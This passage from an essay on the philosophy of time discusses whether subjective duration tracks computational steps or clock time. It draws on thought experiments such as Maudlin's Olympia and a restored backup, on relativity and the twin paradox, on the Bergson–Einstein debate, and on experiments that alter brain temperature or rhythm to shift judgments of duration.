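A reader of the blog post imagined a day that begins with a sensation of red and ends with a sensation of green. Any stream of experience exactly like that day, the reader argued, must include a sensation of green that objectively comes after one of red. Pruss replied with a counterexample involving time travel. Someone might see red in the morning, then travel back to the previous day and see green. The green comes first by the calendar but later in the traveller's life. The reader's claim would hold in this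 case only if we counted the traveller's internal time as objective, and then the gears might have an objective internal time too.

Even if this reply succeeds, it determines the order of the experiences but not how long they last. A causal chain determines that one gear's movement depends on another's, but not whether two links last equally long or whether a thousand links make up a second. A step theorist would still have to choose a unit of duration.

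Real gears would not raise the problem, because they would turn one after another. Steel bends slightly, and a push travels through it at about five kilometres per second. The dilemma is about whether a computational theory depends on time in principle, not about any buildable machine.

### Restoring Alice from a backup

Pruss also describes a case in which causal order seems to give the wrong answer. Alice is a conscious computer that runs deterministically. She thinks about calculus on days 1 to 4, and an operator then backs up her memory. She thinks about the foundations of mathematics on day 5 and group theory on day 6. The operator then restores the backup, so she thinks about foundations again on day 7, and then the operator switches her off.

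No computation on day 6 contributes to what Alice thinks on day 7. But suppose she found day 5 very unpleasant. Pruss thinks it would be rational for her, at the end of day 6, to dread the restoration because her next experiences will be unpleasant. If so, day 7 follows day 6 in her experience, and computational causes do not determine the order.

| | By clock time | By cause | By content |
|---|---|---|---|
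| The Copy's reversed count | Ten to one | One to ten | One to ten |
| The life in gears | All at once | In the usual order | In the usual order |
| Alice's last three days | Days 5, 6, 7 | Day 4 leads to days 5 and 6, and separately to day 7 | Day 7 seems to follow day 4 |

A step theorist can reply that Alice's history branches after day 4. If the operator had loaded the backup onto a second computer on day 5, there would have been two Alices at once, and we wouldn't say the second one's thoughts came next for the first. Loading it onto the same computer two days later arguably makes no important difference. On this view, Alice might still feel sorry for whoever wakes up on day 7, but that person's experiences won't come next in her own stream.

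Pruss's answer is easier to accept if we compare the restoration to amnesia. If someone knew that a drug would erase their last two days and that a painful operation would follow, they would have good reason to dread the operation. But they would still have the same brain, with most of its connections unchanged. Whether Alice is more like the amnesiac or more like someone with a copy depends on whether keeping the same hardware matters.

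It also affects how long Alice has lived. The computer has run her for seven days, the longest causal chain covers six, and on day 7 she would say it was her fifth day.

If the inputs are the same, day 7 repeats day 5 exactly. In Egan's novel, the neurosurgeon John Vines makes a Copy of himself that begs him to end the experiment. He ends it, but then runs the same simulation several more times, reasoning that an exact repeat can't cause any additional distress. By that reasoning, day 7 would add nothing to the unpleasantness of day 5, and Alice would have no reason to dread it. The step view, as usually stated, covers only how long one run of the states lasts for the mind, so it doesn't settle whether a second run adds any experience.

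### Maudlin's water machine

When Vines repeats the simulation, the computer calculates every state again, but a replay would only reproduce the states, as a videotape does. Campero and colleagues mention the philosopher Colin Klein's suggestion that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states without carrying out a computation. A film of someone multiplying 3 by 3 would show 9 even if we changed the question, whereas a calculator has to answer other questions correctly too.

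In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) uses this difference to argue against computational theories of consciousness. Maudlin imagines a computer made of water tanks, whose full and empty tanks serve as 1s and 0s, running a program that is supposed to produce an experience. We record which tanks fill and empty during one run, then build a simpler machine, Olympia, that reproduces those changes. In Olympia, a hose moves along a row of tanks, filling some and knocking the stoppers out of others. But the hose would do the same thing whatever the program required, so Olympia is not yet running the program.

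Next we add machinery that would take over and carry out the program correctly if a tank weren't in the expected state. The system now responds as it should to every possible starting arrangement, so it seems to run the program. During the recorded run, however, every tank is in the expected state, so the extra machinery never moves.

Finally, we jam the extra machinery. Olympia can no longer handle other starting arrangements, so by the same standard it has stopped running the program. Yet the hose and the water do exactly what they did before. If running the program produces the experience, jamming idle machinery makes the experience disappear. Maudlin assumes instead that two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it. According to Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations*, Maudlin concludes that no computational theory of consciousness is possible,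 because any such theory conflicts with this assumption unless a trivial process like the hose's is enough for consciousness.

A computationalist could give up the assumption and say that idle parts matter. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) instead appeals to what actually happens in the machine, arguing that a system computes only if the input is an active cause of its activity. In the ordinary water computer, a full tank helps to determine what happens next. In Olympia, the hose moves along and does the same things regardless, so the machine isn't computing even when the extra machinery works. Hardcastle gives a similar reply, that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the computations a machine actually performs.

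The reply depends on what counts as "active". When the extra machinery is connected, the contents of the tanks make a difference in one sense, because a wrongly filled tank would set the machinery in motion. The reply therefore has to distinguish a tank that drives the next step from one that merely fails to set off the machinery. That distinction seems reasonable, but it requires an account of causation that goes beyond what would have happened if the tanks had been different.

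If we accept it, A and B pass the test, because the processor uses each saved state to calculate the next. Pruss's gears and layers also pass if causes can act instantly. A printed stack of Life generations fails, since no sheet causes the one above it. If the computer translates the Copy's states one by one from a code, the coded states pass but the ordinary versions fail. The brain transducer passes, because the state of each frozen brain determines how the machine builds the next. Anyone who shares Shiller's intuition that nobody has an experience there therefore needs to require integrity as well as the right causes.

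## What relativity does and does not show

Pruss's suggestion that a thing might have an internal time of its own has a partial precedent in physics. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, two people can part and meet again after one has lived ten years and the other six. A fast digital mind, such as an upload that lives a thousand years while its operator lives one, may seem to be another case of the same thing. The title of the forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* suggests this comparison.

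### The travelling twin

Proper time is the time that a clock measures as it travels from one event to another. Suppose one twin stays on Earth while the other flies to a point four light years away at 0.8 times the speed of light, turns round at once and flies back at the same speed. Each leg takes five years by clocks on Earth. For steady motion in a straight line, the proper time τ satisfies

τ² = t² − x²

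where t is the time in years and x the distance in light years, both measured from Earth. On each leg τ² = 5² − 4² = 9, so the traveller's clock advances by three years. The whole trip takes ten years on Earth and six on the ship. The ratio of the two depends only on the speed:

1/√(1 − 0.8²) = 1/0.6 = 5/3

If the speed v varies, the proper time is the sum over many short stretches,

τ = ∫ √(1 − v²/c²) dt

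where c is the speed of light.

The travelling twin is younger at the reunion because only that twin's path through space and time has a turn in it, even though from the ship the Earth appears to fly away and come back. The textbook chapter *Trip to Canopus* explains this with two car journeys from Laredo in Texas to Duluth in Minnesota. One driver goes straight north and covers 2,000 kilometres, while the other goes by way of Cincinnati and covers 2,800. Each could say that the other's route diverged from their own, but only the route through Cincinnati has a sharp turn. A turn makes a journey through space longer, but it makes the proper time shorter because of the minus sign in the formula.

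In 1971, Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating tested the prediction by flying four atomic clocks around the world on commercial airliners, first east and then west. Their clocks lost about 59 nanoseconds on the eastward trip and gained about 273 on the westward one, compared with clocks that stayed at the US Naval Observatory. The predicted changes were a loss of about 40 nanoseconds and a gain of about 275, including the effect of weaker gravity at high altitude, which makes clocks run faster. The results differed by direction because the Earth's rotation already carries clocks on the ground eastward.

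### Why a fast computer is a different case

*Trip to Canopus* adds that the traveller's biological clock runs at the same rate as every other good clock on board. If the traveller's thoughts carried on at the Earth's rate while the ship's clocks slowed, the traveller could use the mismatch to detect that the ship was moving at a steady speed, and relativity rules out any such test. The travelling twin therefore has six years' worth of heartbeats, meals and thoughts in six years of proper time. A processor that completes a billion cycles per second on Earth also completes a billion per second on the ship, as measured by the ship's clocks.

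On the ship, the number of computational steps stays proportional to proper time. Speeding up a program, by contrast, makes the computer complete more steps in the same proper time. The twin case shows that two people can live through different amounts of experience when different amounts of proper time pass for them. It gives no evidence about whether one mind experiences more than another when it goes through more steps in the same proper time.

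The difference is clearest if we compare the travelling twin with an emulation that stays on Earth and runs at 0.6 times the speed of a brain. The table's last column shows how many years' worth of normal brain activity each mind goes through. For an emulation, this is its model time.

| | Earth time | Proper time | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin on Earth | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
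| Twin on the ship | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Emulation on Earth, 0.6 times normal speed | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| Emulation on Earth, 1,000 times normal speed | 10 years | 10 years | 10,000 years |
| Emulation on the ship, 1,000 times normal speed | 10 years | 6 years | 6,000 years |

On the step view, the last column of the table gives the experienced time, and on the clock-time view, the column before it does. The two views give the same answer for both twins but different answers for all three emulations. To someone on Earth, the travelling twin and the slow emulation look equally slow, but only the emulation is slow when measured by a clock beside it. Dyson's slowed-down creatures are also slow by that measure.

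For the emulation on the ship, the two effects multiply. If r is the execution speed by a clock beside the computer, the model time is

∫ r dτ = 1,000 × 6 years = 6,000 years

An observer on Earth would calculate that the computer completes 600 years of model time per Earth year, while the crew would calculate 1,000 per ship year. Relativity explains the factor of 3/5 between these figures, which changes only if the ship's motion changes. The factor of 1,000 depends on how fast the computer runs the model, which an engineer on board could easily change.

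A better defence of the comparison starts from Vinck's point, in *Revisiting the Einstein-Bergson debate*, that if our clocks and thoughts all slowed down equally, we would not experience any slowing. The same is true of the travelling twin, and of a woman in a closed simulation when the operator slows the program. Perhaps, then, model time is the proper time of her world, and the clock beside the computer no more determines how much time she experiences than a clock on Earth does for the twin.

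However, any accurate clock that travels with the twin would match the twin's own pace of life, whereas an ordinary clock travelling with the simulated woman's computer would not match hers. In relativity, proper time belongs to a path through space and time, and the only such path her mind has is that of the hardware. A step theorist can still say that only the clocks inside the simulation matter to her, but would have to justify this with an argument about minds and programs, such as the replacement argument, and not with physics.

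### Which clock the clock-time view should use

Relativity might seem to cause more trouble for the clock-time view. A toothache that lasts an hour on the ship lasts 100 minutes according to observers on Earth. If observers disagree about how long a pain lasts, perhaps it has no objective duration.

Mogensen replies in an endnote that we can identify a pain's objective duration with its proper time, as measured by an idealised clock that travels with the sufferer. Observers in relative motion disagree about the time between the start and end of the toothache, but they all calculate the same proper time. On Earth, they find that the toothache took 100 minutes, during which the ship moved 80 light minutes, so the proper time was

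√(100² − 80²) = 60 minutes

The clock-time formula then becomes

A = ∫ I(τ) dτ

and gives every observer the same amount of pain. On this definition, the travelling twin has six years of experience and the other twin has ten, which is also what the step view implies. Relativity refutes only the idea that everyone's experience follows one universal clock, on which both twins would have lived for ten years. None of the four views about duration needs such a clock.

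All observers agree on how much proper time the toothache lasts and how many steps the computer completes during it, so their agreement is no reason to choose seconds over steps.

Using a clock that travels with the sufferer makes sense only if the pain travels with them too. Nautilus' *Consciousness Is In Your Head. I Consulted Einstein* (2023) argues from relativity that experiences are located in the brain. Observers in relative motion disagree about whether events in different places happen at the same time. So if an experience happens at the same time as the brain events behind it according to every observer, it must be where those events are. Someone who thinks experiences have no location would deny that the two are simultaneous for every observer. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows where the clock-time theorist should put the clock, but not whether a clock measures the amount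 of experience.

### Bergson's objection to Einstein

The French philosopher Henri Bergson told Einstein at a meeting in Paris on 6 April 1922 that the physicists' time left out time as people live it. Bergson's *Remarks on the Theory of Relativity*, published in English translation in 2020, describes how people come to believe in a single time for everything. Each of us feels our inner life as a continuous flow and extends that flow to the things we perceive. We then imagine other people whose surroundings overlap with ours, and others beyond them, until one time seems to cover the whole universe. Bergson called this universal time only a hypothesis, but thought it well founded and compatible with relativity. Einstein replied that there was psychological time and physicists' time, but no separate philosophers' time.

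In a book published later that year, Bergson discussed twins called Peter and Paul. Paul leaves the Earth in a projectile at 0.99995 times the speed of light and returns after 200 years by Peter's clock. Relativity implies that Paul has aged two years. Bergson denied this. He argued that Paul could equally regard himself as at rest and Peter as the traveller, so both must live through 200 years. He compared the slow time that Peter attributes to Paul to the tiny figure a painter uses to show someone far away, who isn't really that small.

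The comparison works while the twins are moving apart at a steady speed, since each then calculates that the other's clock is running slow. It fails when they meet again and only one has aged 200 years. Vinck explains that the situation isn't symmetrical, because Paul feels a force when the projectile turns round and Peter doesn't. Bergson knew about the acceleration but thought it was reciprocal, like steady motion.

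Savitt (2020), in *What Bergson Should Have Said to Einstein*, suggests that Bergson could have accepted the physics and still held that time is succession. On this view, events succeed one another along each twin's path, so each path has genuine time, but no single time covers both. This seems right about the twins, but it doesn't help with fast minds because, as with Pruss's gears, the order of events doesn't determine how long they last.

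Bergson might have rejected the question. According to Vinck, he held that we can count things only by setting them side by side in an imagined space, whereas conscious states run into one another and differ in quality before we divide them up. If so, neither steps nor seconds measure lived time itself, and Bergson's view is fairly close to Lee's no-metric view. Their arguments are very different, since Lee builds the stream of consciousness out of separate atoms. Bergson also departed from his own view when he discussed the twins, because his conclusion that both lived for 200 years puts a number on what each lived through.

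*Time as Form* argues that the quarrel between Einstein and Bergson was mainly about what it means for distant events to happen at the same time, and that psychological time was a side issue. Einstein's definition uses a clock next to each event, so Bergson asked how near the clock has to be. Intelligent microbes, he argued, would find the gap between a clock and a nearby event enormous, and would insist on putting their own tiny clocks at both ends before agreeing that the clock reading and the event were simultaneous.

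### Minds spread across space

If someone sees a flash and hears a click together, the brain events involved may be several centimetres apart, and observers in relative motion can disagree about which came first. Lee discusses how consciousness fits into relativity in *Consciousness in a Space-Time World* (2007). In *Complex experience, relativity and abandoning simultaneity*, Power argues from special relativity that the structure of an experience must be extended over time. If the parts of an experience occurred in different places at the same instant for one observer, they would occur at different times for another, so it is hard to see how the experience could be momentary in itself.

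This consideration gives little support to the extensional model, on which hearing half a second of music takes about half a second. Observers can disagree about the order of two events only if light couldn't travel from one to the other in the time between them. Events 15 centimetres apart in a brain would have to occur within half a nanosecond of each other, which is about a billionth of the half-second that Dainton estimates for the specious present. Lee's atoms last much longer than half a nanosecond because the underlying brain processes do.

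The gap could matter more for a digital mind spread over distant computers. Light takes ten milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres. If an emulation ran a thousand times faster than a brain on processors that far apart, ten seconds of model time would pass while light travelled between them. Observers could then disagree about which of two steps on different processors came first, even if the steps were several seconds apart in model time.

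Observers in relative motion can disagree about the order of two steps only if neither step affects the other. If one step contributes to another, a signal has had time to pass between them, and every observer puts them in the same order. When no signal could have passed, either order leads to the same later states. A step theorist can therefore treat the computation as a network of causes rather than a single series of states of the whole machine. In this network, some pairs of steps have no fixed order in physical time.

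The clock-time view has a different problem with such minds, because proper time is measured along a single path through spacetime and the parts of these minds follow different paths. In a human body the effect is negligible. Clocks run slightly faster higher up, so if someone stood upright for eighty years, the top of their brain would age about 40 nanoseconds more than the bottom. The clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day relative to clocks on the ground. If a digital mind ran partly on such a satellite and partly on the ground, a headache that lasted all day would have two slightly different proper times, and a clock-time theorist would need a rule for combining them.

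## What happens when brain processes run faster or slower

Relativity doesn't predict how experience changes when a brain does more processing in the same proper time. Researchers have come closer to testing this by cooling parts of animals' brains, warming people in baths, applying weak electric currents and dropping volunteers from a tower. But they measured behaviour, mostly judgments of duration, rather than how much experience the subjects had. Nobody has yet sped up or slowed down all of a brain's processes without changing anything else.

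### Cooling the finch's song area

An adult zebra finch sings a phrase lasting between half a second and a second, made of syllables about a tenth of a second long. Its timing varies by only about 1 per cent from one performance to the next. In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) describe cooling a forebrain area called HVC in ten singing finches. All ten birds' phrases became longer, by 17 to 45 per cent. On average, each degree of cooling lengthened the phrases by 2.8 per cent, but the sounds themselves hardly changed.

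The slowing was nearly uniform. Each degree of cooling stretched the fine structure within syllables by 2.9 per cent, the intervals between syllable starts by 3.1 per cent, and the intervals between phrase starts by 3.2 per cent. Long and Fee suggest that groups of neurons in HVC activate one another in sequence, and that cooling slightly delays each step.

They also cooled RA, the next area along the pathway, in four birds. After accounting for some unintended cooling of HVC, they found no effect on the song's timing. Yet in anaesthetised birds, cooling RA by 10°C cut the steady firing of its neurons to about two-fifths of the normal rate. A process can therefore slow down a great deal without slowing the behaviour it contributes to. Measuring a finch's time by the speed of its neurons would give very different results for HVC and RA.

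Cooling also does more than slow the brain down. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports that cooling HVC by up to 5°C in seven canaries stretched their syllables, but further cooling broke many syllables into shorter pieces. Dyson's warning about the snake applies here too, because temperature doesn't change every process in proportion.

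The finch experiment shows that HVC helps to time the song, but it doesn't show how long the song seemed to the bird. None of the four views about duration predicts which brain area times a song, so it would not have counted against any of them if cooling HVC had made no difference.

### Warming and cooling the rat's striatum

In *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, rats learned to judge whether the interval between two tones was shorter or longer than 1.5 seconds. The intervals ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 seconds, and the rats chose one side for short and the other for long. They made almost no mistakes with the shortest and longest intervals and more with those near 1.5 seconds.

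During such intervals, activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, passes through a fairly regular sequence of patterns, which runs faster when a rat goes on to call the interval long. In *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision*, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) changed the temperature of the striatum to test whether this speed affects the judgment. Rats were more likely to call a given interval short when the striatum was cooled, and long when it was warmed.

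Suppose cooling slows the sequence by 10 per cent. After 1.6 seconds, the striatum has reached only the pattern it normally reaches after 1.44 seconds, so the rat judges the interval to be short. The striatum does not reach the pattern for 1.5 seconds until 1.67 seconds have passed.

The rats' movements did not speed up or slow down to match. The Champalimaud Foundation's *The Timekeeper Within* (2023) reports preliminary evidence that changing the temperature of the cerebellum, another part of the brain, affects continuous movement. It also reports that the researchers measured how temperature affected the speed of neural activity triggered by pulses of light in anaesthetised rats. They inferred that the same change occurred in rats making judgments, which is plausible because the judgments shifted in the expected direction.

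The cooling result is good causal evidence that a rat's judgment of duration depends on the speed of a particular process. It fits well with Lee's no-metric view, which includes an internal timekeeper, but the other three views also allow a brain to judge time this way. If cooling the striatum had made no difference, defenders of all four views could have concluded that the timekeeper was somewhere else.

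### Fevers, cold water and hot baths

The first human studies had very small samples. *Psychological and physiological implications of time perception* (Tamm, 2014) describes how, in 1927, Marcel François asked two people to produce intervals while he warmed them with electric currents. In 1933, Hudson Hoagland added observations of his wife, who counted seconds while she had a fever. He proposed that a chemical clock in the brain runs faster when it is warmer.

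A faster internal clock has opposite effects on two common timing tasks. Suppose the clock normally ticks ten times a second and heat raises the rate to eleven. A person judging a ten-second sound counts 110 ticks and says it lasted eleven seconds. Someone asked to produce a ten-second interval stops at 100 ticks, after about 9.1 seconds.

Hines, Poulter and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency matters*, review several later studies of the second kind:

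| | Change in temperature | Change in the intervals people produced |
|---|---|---|
| Hancock, heated helmet | 0.8°C warmer | "41 seconds" fell from 46.0 to 40.0 seconds |
| Baddeley, 20 divers in cold water | 1.3°C cooler | "One minute" rose from about 64 to 70 seconds |
| Aschoff, seven people living underground | A few tenths of a degree warmer, from natural variation | "Ten seconds" could fall by about a second |

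Wearden and Penton-Voak (1995), in *Feeling the heat*, reviewed experiments from 1927 to 1993 and found the same direction of effect in almost all of them, though few had involved cooling. The direction is therefore well established, but the explanation is less certain. The sizes of the effects are a reason to doubt that warmth simply makes neurons run faster. Hancock's intervals fell by 13 per cent and Baddeley's rose by 9 per cent. If temperature had affected them at the same rate as it affected the finches' song, the changes would have been only about 2 and 4 per cent. Human timing might depend on a process more sensitive to temperature, but heat and cold also affect people in other ways.

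Wearden and Penton-Voak think arousal is the most promising explanation. Baddeley's results count somewhat against this, because the divers' rate of counting correlated more closely with their temperature (median 0.5) than with their heart rate (median 0.2). People also vary too much for a simple clock driven by metabolism, as Hancock (1984) concluded in *An Endogenous Metric for the Control of Perception of Brief Temporal Intervals*.

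*Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines* (Van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues, 2019) reports a more recent experiment with better controls. Twenty-nine men learned to produce one-second intervals, then were tested in baths at 36°C and 38°C on different days. The analysis included 27 of them. The men produced shorter intervals in the warmer bath, and the difference in interval length between the baths grew by about a fifth of a standard deviation from the first test to the last. Their heart rates also rose, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of temperature from that of arousal.

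The men also had one second to decide which of two flickering shapes flickered more. They answered faster in the warm bath, but according to the model that best fitted their answers, this was mainly because they settled for less evidence. The rate at which they gathered evidence did not systematically increase. If everything in their brains had run faster, they would probably have gathered evidence faster too, so the warm bath seems a poor approximation to speeding up a whole mind.

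Kingma, Roijendijk and colleagues (2021), in *Time perception and timed decision task performance during passive heat stress*, used similar baths and also tested 29 men. The two teams overlap, so this study may not be an independent replication. According to Hines and colleagues, a higher heart rate in that study went with more accurate estimates of time, not shorter ones.

A step theorist who thinks people usually judge their own subjective duration correctly would predict the direction of these results. If a warm brain runs more steps per second, a minute by the clock contains more than a minute of subjective time, and people should stop counting early. If warmth had made no difference, this theorist would have had to say that the brain corrects for its temperature or that the extra steps go unnoticed. The clock-time view makes no such prediction, because it concerns how much experience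 a minute contains, not how well people estimate one.

The way time was measured also limits the evidence. Most of the studies in Wearden and Penton-Voak's review used intervals under 100 seconds, and participants were probably counting. The speedup may be in the counting, which is a sequence of actions like a finch's song, and someone can count too fast without feeling that time is passing slowly.

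### Changing the alpha rhythm

If the brain keeps time by counting cycles of its alpha rhythm, faster cycles should make things seem to last longer. Mioni, Shelp and colleagues (2020), in *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception*, tested this in 18 people. They first measured each person's alpha frequency, which averaged 10.4 cycles per second. Participants learned the duration of a grey circle shown for 600 milliseconds, then judged whether circles shown for 300 to 900 milliseconds lasted equally long. Meanwhile, a weak alternating current passed through the back of the head at the person's alpha frequency, or two cycles per second above or below it.

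For someone with a ten-cycle rhythm, 600 milliseconds normally contains six cycles. At twelve cycles per second, six cycles take 500 milliseconds, so a circle shown for less time should seem to match. At eight, they take 750 milliseconds, so a circle shown for longer should. The judgments shifted in these directions. The difference between the fast and slow currents was moderately large, at 0.68 standard deviations, but neither condition differed reliably from stimulation at the person's own frequency. The precision of the judgments did not change, although a faster rhythm might have been expected to improve it if alpha cycles were the frames of a discrete visual system.

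Mioni and colleagues did not record brain activity after the stimulation, so they didn't show that the current had changed anyone's alpha rhythm. *Binding Mechanisms in Visual Perception and Their Link With Neural Oscillations* describes another experiment in which recordings showed that a similar technique had shifted the rhythm in only six of twelve people.

Related findings are mixed. Mioni and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which stimulation at 20 cycles per second affected time judgments but stimulation in the alpha range did not, although that experiment targeted a different brain area and did not match the frequency to each person. In *Temporal binding window and sense of agency are related processes*, people combined two events over a narrower interval when the current ran at 14 cycles per second than when it ran at eight, but the study did not stimulate another part of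 the head for comparison. *Individual alpha frequency tACS modifies the detection of space–time optical illusion* (Neri, Catrambone and colleagues, 2025) also reports that stimulation affected an illusion involving time. Such results support a link between alpha and the timing of perception, but an effect on an illusion does not replicate an effect on judged duration.

Even a secure result would not favour one of the four views, because each can accept that the brain uses alpha cycles as one clue to duration. If the current had made no difference, that would probably have weakened either the alpha theory of timing or confidence in the stimulation.

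### A two-and-a-half-second fall

Accident survivors say that time slowed down. If this happened because their whole perception sped up, they should have been able to see things that normally change too fast to see, as in a slow-motion film. Stetson and colleagues tested this by dropping volunteers backwards from a tower into a net, a fall of 31 metres that took 2.49 seconds.

Each volunteer wore a device like a large wristwatch that switched rapidly between a number and its negative image. When the images alternate fast enough, they blend and the number becomes unreadable. Twenty people took a test on the ground to find the fastest rate each could read, and the device was then set slightly faster than that. In daylight, the average limit was a cycle of 47 milliseconds, so the device typically ran at about 41. If fear had made vision 36 per cent faster, the limit would have dropped to about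 35 milliseconds and most people could have read the number. The volunteers read it no better while falling than a comparison group did on the ground.

The 36 per cent figure comes from only seven of the volunteers. Before jumping, they watched someone else fall and used a stopwatch to time their own imagined fall, averaging 2.17 seconds. Afterwards they timed the fall as they remembered it, averaging 2.96 seconds. The imagined fall was 13 per cent shorter than the real one and the remembered fall was 19 per cent longer, so much of the difference comes from underestimating the fall beforehand.

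Stetson and colleagues suggest that frightening events leave richer memories, which people later mistake for a sign that the events lasted longer. Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, notes that Arstila and Phillips prefer the explanation that the brain processes information faster in danger. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it tested how finely vision separates rapid images, and a falling person's thoughts could speed up while that limit stayed the same. It does count against the idea that everything in the mind speeds up together by about a third.

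Later work suggests that the kind of emotion matters. *The mind's clock in sport* (2026) describes a study in which novice skydivers who were more afraid remembered the jump as longer, and those who were more excited remembered it as shorter. But another study gives its result in its title, *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect*. Neither study repeats the test of visual resolution.

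The free-fall experiment could have weakened Lee's position more than the other views, because he argues that distortions of time don't spread through the whole of experience. If the volunteers had read the numbers, judged duration and visual resolution would have changed together. Lee could have replied that fear had sped up several separate mechanisms at once, but his argument would have been weaker. Either result would have been compatible with the step view, the clock-time view and the physical-process view, since none of them implies anything about what fear does to the brain.

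### Why duration judgments cannot measure experience

Suppose the brain's timekeeper, the whole brain, or the brain and its surroundings together ran twice as fast. The table shows how long a familiar event would seem to last, judged by standards the person learned before the speedup, and how much experience the event would contain according to two of the views. Figures are multiples of the normal value.

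| What runs twice as fast | Judged duration | Amount on the step view | Amount on the clock-time view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the timekeeper | 2 | About 1 | 1 |
| The whole brain | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The brain and its surroundings | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The rat experiment belongs in the first row, as does the alpha experiment if the current worked as intended. The amount of experience barely changes on either view, so even someone who accepts the step view can conclude that judged duration may change without a matching change in the amount of experience.

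Warming a person comes closer to the case in the second row, but the change is only a few per cent, and warming also causes discomfort and a faster heartbeat. Even a perfect version would not show which view is right. The step theorist would say that the person had judged correctly, because the event contained twice as much experience. The clock-time theorist would say that the person had misjudged because their timekeeper ran fast. Lee would accept the judgment but deny that the experience had a felt length, so the judgment could be neither right nor wrong about it.

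An operator could run the experiments in the second and third rows exactly on a brain emulation, without a fever or racing heart. But we can already work out from the program what the emulation would say in each case, and its answers would be the same whichever column gave the true amount of experience.
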